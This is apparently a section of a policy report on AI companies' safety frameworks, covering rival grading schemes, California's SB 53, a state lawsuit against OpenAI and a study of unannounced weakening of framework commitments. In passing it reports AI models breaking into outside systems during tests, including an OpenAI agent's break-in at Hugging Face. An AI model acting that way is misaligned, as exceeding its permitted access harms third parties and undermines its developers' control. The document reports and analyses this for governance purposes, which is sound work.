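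*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades only the text of twelve companies' safety frameworks, using 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100% and gave lower marks for "we may consider" than for "we will". The median company scored 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the median company could triple its score by copying the others.

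| Company | Transparency Index 2025, rank among these five | AI Safety Index 2026, overall | AI Safety Index 2026, frameworks only | Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | C+ | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | 3 | C | C+ | 33% |
| Google | 2 | C | C | 20% |
| Meta | 4 | D+ | C- | 21% |
| xAI | 5 | F | D | 16% |

*The five companies that all three groups scored.*

All three groups put Anthropic first and xAI last, and differ only on the order of the companies in between. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the graders read many of the same documents. The Future of Life Institute's own experts gave the marks for its frameworks grade, but they also used SaferAI's indicators and evidence. An evidence sheet the institute gave its graders in late 2025 shares several headings with the paper by Stelling and colleagues, such as "Identification of Unknown Risks".

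The graders disagree much more about DeepSeek. In the Transparency Index it scored close to OpenAI and Meta, but the Future of Life Institute gave it an F. DeepSeek earned 44% of the points for disclosures about computing power, while OpenAI earned none, but DeepSeek has not published a safety framework. A company's general transparency score could easily mislead a reader who wants to know how openly the company discusses severe risks.

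Each method also has weaknesses. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework contained a commitment, not whether the commitment was sensible or the company kept it. They give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third. The Future of Life Institute's grade for information sharing covers matters other than disclosure, such as whether a company endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot distinguish poor transparency from poor safety practice.

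Repeated grading has not produced a large improvement. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) graded seven of the same companies, and their average score rose only from 1.40 to 1.47 a year later, on a scale that runs to 4.3. Six scored higher, but none gained more than 0.26 points. xAI fell from 1.23 to 0.65 and, for the first time since the index began, did not answer the survey. Some indicators and graders also changed, so even the small average gain may not be real.

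### The first year of SB 53

Before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, twelve companies had voluntarily published safety frameworks. Six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), had promised frameworks at the Seoul summit but not published them.

California's law seems to have had some effect on the largest American developers. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, just before the law took effect. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, although the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and truly independent audits. However, the EU's enforcement powers were due to begin in August 2026, so California's law may not have been the main reason for these changes.

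California's SB 53 has not stopped companies from promising less. The institute found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a dangerous threshold. The law allows such changes if the company publishes the revised framework with a justification.

Outsiders cannot easily tell what SB 53 added to reports on individual models, because companies may put the required information in system cards they would have published anyway. Some of the most revealing disclosures of 2026, about models that broke into outside systems during tests, were probably voluntary. Incident reports companies sent to the state would not appear in public figures until 2027.

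#### An alleged breach and a lawsuit

In an early accusation under the law, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). The framework requires special safeguards against deception and sabotage for models with a high cybersecurity risk. The group said that the model had reached that level, but that OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before release.

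OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. But it called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had used the safety report published with the model to try to clarify what the framework meant. If companies can explain unclear promises on the day they release a model, the attorney general may find it hard to prove that they broke those promises.

California's main action against OpenAI was prompted by an incident rather than a missing report. In August 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation into the OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) states that the department was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law.

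California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, 2026). The state alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The accusations include deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

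A state can sue over deception or a public nuisance without a law like SB 53, so the case is weak evidence that the new reporting duties work. The case could still affect what companies disclose, because a company that expects lawsuits over its safety claims may check them more carefully or make fewer of them.

### How much companies change without saying so

Scores and laws both depend on the current text of a company's framework, which keeps changing. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much of this change a reader could learn about from the company's own announcements. Zhu collected the public versions of the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one after the Seoul summit, and traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI.

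Zhu counted any statement from "we must" to "we may" as a commitment. A change was material if it affected the commitment's scope, threshold or firmness, who had to act, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. Zhu then checked whether the company's changelog, announcement or other account of the revision mentioned the change.

Suppose the hypothetical developer Alder drops a promise to let outsiders test its models for biological risks. If Alder states this in its changelog, the change is announced. If Alder writes only that it "revised the section on outside testing", the change is partially announced. If Alder doesn't mention outside testing in the changelog, the change is silent.

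The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company's account does not identify. It has two forms:

Strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*

Lenient rate = *S* / *M*

The eight pairs for which the company had published an account contained 392 material changes (*M*), of which 118 were silent (*S*) and 134 were partially announced (*P*). The strict rate, which counts both silent and partially announced changes, was 252/392, or 64%. The lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, was 118/392, or 30%.

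| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0* | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1* | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2* | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026* | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0* | 24 | 71% | 25% |
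| **All eight** | **392** | **64%** | **30%** |

*An asterisk marks a revision made after SB 53 took effect.*

The other four pairs were all from xAI, which published no account of its revisions. Its June 2026 version contained 44 material changes, 24 of which weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. If these amounted to a "material modification" of the framework under SB 53, xAI would have had to publish a justification within 30 days. Zhu does not assess whether xAI broke the law.

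Revisions can make a framework harder to compare, as happened at Google DeepMind. An earlier version set a threshold at AI "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" research from 2020–2024 rates. The next version referred only to "historical rates", though the company's announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. A reader could have checked a measured speed-up against the old threshold but would struggle to do so with the new one.

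#### Whether companies hide bad news

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230, or 75%, weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. Counting the 173 new commitments as improvements lowers that share to 48% of all material changes.

On the strict measure, companies did not identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the rates were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. So companies were about as likely to omit a weakening entirely as a strengthening, but were vaguer about the weakenings they mentioned. Zhu does not claim that they meant to hide anything, since the people who write changelogs may concentrate on the new features they championed.

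Redlines, which mark every change in the text, helped disclosure, but long explanations did not seem to help much. Anthropic published redlines for five of its seven revisions. Zhu treated these five as having no silent changes, and a full check of one supported this. Anthropic published no redline for its largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0. It explained at length why it had loosened its pause commitments, but did not mention that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

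#### Before and after SB 53

The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five after. With so few revisions, the difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that California's requirement that companies justify changes made those changes easier to find.

Companies added more commitments after California's law took effect, with new commitments rising from 26% to 46% of material changes. Meta made more than half of the later commitments, and without Meta the later figure would be 34%. California's law is a plausible reason for Meta's longer framework because Meta has not signed the EU's Code of Practice, although it must still comply with the EU's AI Act.

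Both results make sense given what the laws require. SB 53 requires a company to justify changes to its framework, and the EU's Code requires it to give the AI Office a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. A company can satisfy either rule with a general description. Zhu recommends requiring companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment.

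#### How far to trust the figures

Zhu, the study's only author, wrote the coding rules and made the final decisions. Claude models made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study, helped with the first round of coding and carried out the later checks. No other person coded the changes independently.

The least reliable judgment was whether a company had announced a change. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 items, and their agreement with Zhu on this point was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were about whether a company had announced a change fully or only partially. That distinction affects the strict rate but not the lenient one, so the lenient rate of 30% is more reliable than the strict rate of 64%.

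The rates also depend on how finely a researcher divides the text. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Even so, a reader who relied on a company's own account would have missed much of what changed. The study does not compare AI companies with companies in other industries, so it cannot show whether AI companies disclose unusually few of their revisions.

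Scores also go out of date when companies revise their policies. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic the highest mark for version 2.2 of its policy, but the company replaced that version in February 2026, so the mark applies to promises that Anthropic has since changed.

### Why companies hold back

Liability can discourage companies from publishing bad results. Twelve of the 13 companies in the 2025 Transparency Index published tests of their model's abilities, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability results help sell a model, while reported risks could lead to lawsuits from people the model harms. They also think copyright lawsuits discourage companies from disclosing their training data. Detailed promises also create legal risk under SB 53, which penalises large developers that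 break them.

Competition and trade secrets matter most as reasons for withholding information that would help a rival build a better model. Companies spend heavily on computing power and may see it as their main advantage. Developers disclosed the least about computing power for the models that probably used the most of it. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting METR's evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

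Security is a good reason to withhold some details, but companies can use it to withhold too much. Eight of the 13 companies described their protections against model theft in enough detail to earn the point. These included Anthropic and Google, which both cite security as a reason for withholding other information. This suggests companies can often describe a safeguard without helping an attacker.

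Of the motives for withholding results, fear of looking worse than silent rivals is the most closely tied to comparability. In theory, competition should overcome it. Suppose four companies know that their models fail an attack test 1%, 3%, 5% and 9% of the time. Customers who see no figures assume the average, 4.5%, so the two safest companies gain by publishing. The other two then average 7%, so the company at 5% publishes too. Only the worst company stays silent, and customers can guess that its failure rate is the highest.

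This works only if customers know that the companies have results, trust the figures and can compare them. When every company runs a different test, the company with 5% may have attacked its model much harder than the company with 3%, but customers will still think its model is worse. That company may then prefer to publish nothing. The lack of comparable figures is therefore partly a cause of nondisclosure as well as a result of it.

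### Why some companies disclose anyway

IBM scored 95 in the 2025 Transparency Index, while Midjourney and xAI each scored 14. All three are in the same industry, so a company's own priorities clearly matter. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask more questions than consumers do. IBM may also have had less to lose, since it put the cost of its model at only about $10 million. But having business customers does not guarantee openness, since one company refused to take part on the grounds that this kind of transparency did not suit firms that sell to businesses.

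Reputation can also encourage disclosure. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation when it affects their ability to hire or their relations with regulators. This gives companies a reason to publish strong promises, but less reason to keep them if nobody checks.

### Which motives a uniform duty would change

A uniform duty would require every competitor to publish the same information, measured the same way. It would affect some of these motives much more than others.

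| Motive | Effect of a uniform duty |
|---|---|
| Fear of looking worse than silent rivals | Would largely disappear, because no rival could stay silent |
| Competition | Would weaken, because rivals would have to publish too; the leader would still give away the most |
| Trade secrets | Little change; companies would still need redactions or confidential reports |
| Security | Little change, for the same reason |
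| Liability | Silence would carry a legal risk as well, but people could still use published failures in lawsuits |
| Attracting customers and staff | A company could no longer stand out by publishing, but it could by getting better results |

Under SB 53, a company that promises more takes on more legal risk. Requiring every company to publish its results on the same attack test, with the number of attempts and the state of the safeguards, would not have that effect, because the required information would not depend on how ambitious a company's framework was.

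The duty to disclose would also have to cover most competitors. If it applied only above a revenue threshold or only to companies in one country, a large developer might still worry that publishing its failures would make it look worse to customers than a smaller or foreign rival that published nothing.

Fear of liability would be the hardest motive to change. Lawmakers could stop courts from using honestly reported test failures as evidence against a company. Companies would then have less reason to run easy tests or describe the results vaguely, but people harmed by a model could lose their best evidence that its developer knew about the danger.
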